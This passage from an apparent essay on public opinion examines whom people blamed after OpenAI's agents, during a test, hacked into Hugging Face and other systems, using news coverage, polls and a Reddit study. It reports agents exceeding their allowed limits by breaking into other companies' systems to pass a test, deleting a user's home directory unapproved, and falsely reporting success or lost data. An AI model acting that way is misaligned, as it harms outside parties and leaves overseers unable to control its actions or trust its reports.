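More came out about OpenAI's conduct over the following weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The agents had also got into the systems of a Modal Labs customer and a user's account on another service. People who formed an opinion in July therefore did so without knowing about the warning, which would normally increase blame for a company.

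### Rogue, or doing as it was told?

Many reporters described the agent as a rebel. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, wrote that it "ran amok" and escaped confinement. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) describes the model as going rogue and hacking the firm "on its own". OpenAI's statement of 21 July does not use the word "rogue", so the headline writers seem to have added it. The wording can also suggest that the company was making excuses, as in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

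Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes him as saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." On this view, the agent cheated on a test it was told to pass. Woodward also thought that letting it get so far was "probably slightly reckless".

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word "rogue" in the narrower sense that the agent had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended, without developing malicious goals of its own. He also doubted that it had simply done what it was told, since hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

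Woodward and Hobbhahn agree about what happened, and disagree mainly about whether an instruction includes the limits that everyone takes for granted. The closest of Carro and Lagnado's stories to this incident is one in which a man asks only for money and the AI chooses to hack a bank, though here OpenAI both set the task and built the models. Their results would therefore predict that people blame the agent a good deal, and probably blame OpenAI even more.

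### Whom people blamed

Nobody seems to have polled the public about who was to blame for either incident. People's online posts give some idea of their theories, but not of how common each one was.

Some people saw the agent as a tool and blamed OpenAI. On a forum for the EndeavourOS operating system, in a thread called *So an AI agent went rogue. Really?*, one person pointed out that humans had programmed the agent, given it its goals and left it running over the weekend. "How is the agent rogue?" they asked, adding that OpenAI had many questions to answer. The National (2026) reported that a LinkedIn user complained, in a post with more than 1,300 likes, that the press was talking about "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. The user had expected someone to go to prison.

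The tool theory led other people to shrug. After a columnist wrote on the social network Bluesky about further misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, many users replied dismissively, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* sorts their replies into three arguments:

- The hack was a marketing stunt, since a company that depends on investors gains from seeming to have a powerful model.
- Agents have no intentions, so there is nothing to worry about. One user wrote that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action".
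- The models were repeating their training data, which included stories about hackers and science fiction.

The columnist, whose fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, thought that all three were ways to avoid thinking about AI. Little evidence supports the stunt theory in particular. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, and had reported it to law enforcement. By 7 August, Forlini (2026) was reporting in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that the affair was costing OpenAI millions. But the theory was popular enough for the news site Straight Arrow to run the headline *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, and the person on the EndeavourOS forum believed it too. Like some other folk theories, it is right about the company's purpose (OpenAI does want investors to think its models are powerful) and wrong about the mechanism.

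Several of these comments fit the prediction that people who see AI as a tool will blame the company, but they are too few to establish it. The comments also show that the tool theory can support opposite reactions. Someone who thinks all the intent lies in the prompt could hold whoever wrote it responsible, or could see the whole episode as normal software behavior.

Nobody appears to have compared people who read the word "rogue" with people who read a plainer account, so it is unknown whether the word made people blame the agent more. Some people still blamed OpenAI. Hobbhahn, who accepted the word, insisted that a company building AI has to be able to contain it. The columnist argued that the models were not fully under their makers' control but that their makers were still responsible.

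Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, comes closest to a national measure of the public's reaction. Asked after a summer of headlines about rogue agents which concerned them more, 52% of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. But the question was about future dangers, and someone who fears human misuse more can still hold the agent responsible for the break-in.

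### Complaints about agents on Reddit

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines what users said about agents over a longer period, using 5.7 million Reddit posts written between 1 January 2025 and 30 June 2026. The researchers used a language model to pick out about 575,000 posts that described harm from AI and sort them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Of these posts, 45% expressed general frustration, about 16% concerned false or inaccurate output and 14% psychological distress. A post could fall into more than one category.

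One subcategory covers runaway agents, and most of its posts describe an agent taking a serious step that the user had not approved and could not stop in time. One person came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. In a neighbouring subcategory, agents reported success at tasks they had not done, such as setting up a system that did not exist. Rowe and colleagues conclude that users worry about what an agent might do and about whether they can tell what it has done. Lemkin's agent, which falsely reported that the data was lost, would fit both subcategories.

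Posts about agents' privacy and security failures rose steeply in early 2026, both in number and as a share of all posts about harm. Rowe and colleagues connect this rise with the release of new agents that could operate a user's computer. It came about half a year after the Replit incident, so people were probably reacting more to agents they had started using than to an incident involving someone else's database. Posts about AI companions support this reading. Grief over losing a companion spiked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced a model that many users were attached to, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model.

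The study has limits as evidence about blame. The researchers recorded who suffered the harm and who was using the AI, but not whom the writer held responsible. They checked 50 of the posts that the software had flagged as describing harm and found that about 30% did not belong, though later steps were meant to remove some of these. Reddit's users are younger, more male and more educated than the public. The data end two weeks before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so they don't cover reactions to it.

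### Opinion was turning before the break-in

American opinion of AI got worse in 2026, but most of the measured change came too early to be a reaction to rogue agents. Pew Research Center interviewed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, before either company had announced anything. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, much the same as in 2023. Among adults under 30, however, that share had risen from 39% in 2024 to 55%.

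Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey run with Bentley University, reports a larger shift. Most of the interviews probably took place before OpenAI's disclosure, since Semafor was covering the results by 29 July, eight days after it. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had found growing fear for jobs by March.

| Belief | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 39% |
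| I trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 27% |
| AI will reduce jobs over 10 years (Gallup) | 73% in 2025 | 79% |
| AI will reduce jobs over 20 years (Pew) | 64% in 2024 | 71% in June |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% in April 2025 | 70% in March |

Some of this is a return to earlier attitudes, since 40% of Americans told Gallup in 2023 that AI does more harm than good. Concern about work is a likelier cause of the changes since 2025 than the Replit database deletion, though that also happened during this period. Fortune (2026) reports an April Gallup poll in which the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI had risen from 22% to 31% in a year. Gallup attributed the rise to fears for entry-level jobs.

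People also worry about their electricity bills, because the data centres that run AI systems use a great deal of power. In February, RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a poll in which 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses. In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People with these concerns can think badly of AI without hearing of an escaped agent.

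### Did distrust spread afterwards?

Quinnipiac asked Americans before and after the Hugging Face break-in whether they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% did in March, up 11 points since April 2025. In September, 53% did. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, random error alone could move the difference by about 4 points either way, so the true change probably lies between a fall of 6 points and a rise of 2, and a large increase is very unlikely.

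Polls on the pace of AI also show no sign of a jump in concern. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63%, based on interviews in February. On 8 October, AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64%, from a poll with the research centre NORC. The one-point gap means little because the pollsters and wording differ.

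Other autumn polls look more alarming. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. News of the break-in reached both parties, so something else must explain most of that gap.

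Party loyalty has also changed who is confident in AI. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 44% of Democrats were confident in August 2026 that AI would act in the public interest, down from 56% in late 2024. Among Republicans, confidence rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%. If distrust had spread from one bad agent, confidence should have fallen in both parties. The share of Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 19% to 30% over the same period, but the surveys were nearly two years apart, and much of the increase may have come before July.

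National polls, then, do not support the prediction that distrust would spread. They test it only roughly, because their questions were about AI in general, and a person could lose trust in agents without changing their mind about AI's effect on daily life. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) may later allow a closer comparison. This survey put the same core questions to about 1,300 adults in February and March and again from 16 June to 19 July. The second round ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so a third would show what changed afterwards.

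One reason for the lack of movement may be that few people had heard the story. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people rated messages about AI risk as they listened. In late July, the script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, and conservatives in particular were not persuaded that AI might cause a catastrophe. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not known about it, many were horrified, and they now found a catastrophe plausible. They compared the incident with *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as commenters on Hugging Face's own announcement had.

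This is the best evidence that one agent's failure can change what people think about AI in general, but it is weak. Engagious gives no numbers, was looking for messages that would build support for regulation, and changed other parts of the script at the same time. The August script also mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, which probably prompted some of the film comparisons.

The two results are compatible. Suppose a quarter of Americans heard about the break-in, and it persuaded one in ten of them that AI does more harm than good. The national figure would rise by 2.5 points, which a poll of 1,000 people could easily miss. Even among people who heard the story, a change in fear may not change their politics. Engagious found in its first round that people supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Similarly, readers of the Corion stories became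 more fearful of AI without becoming more supportive of banning it.
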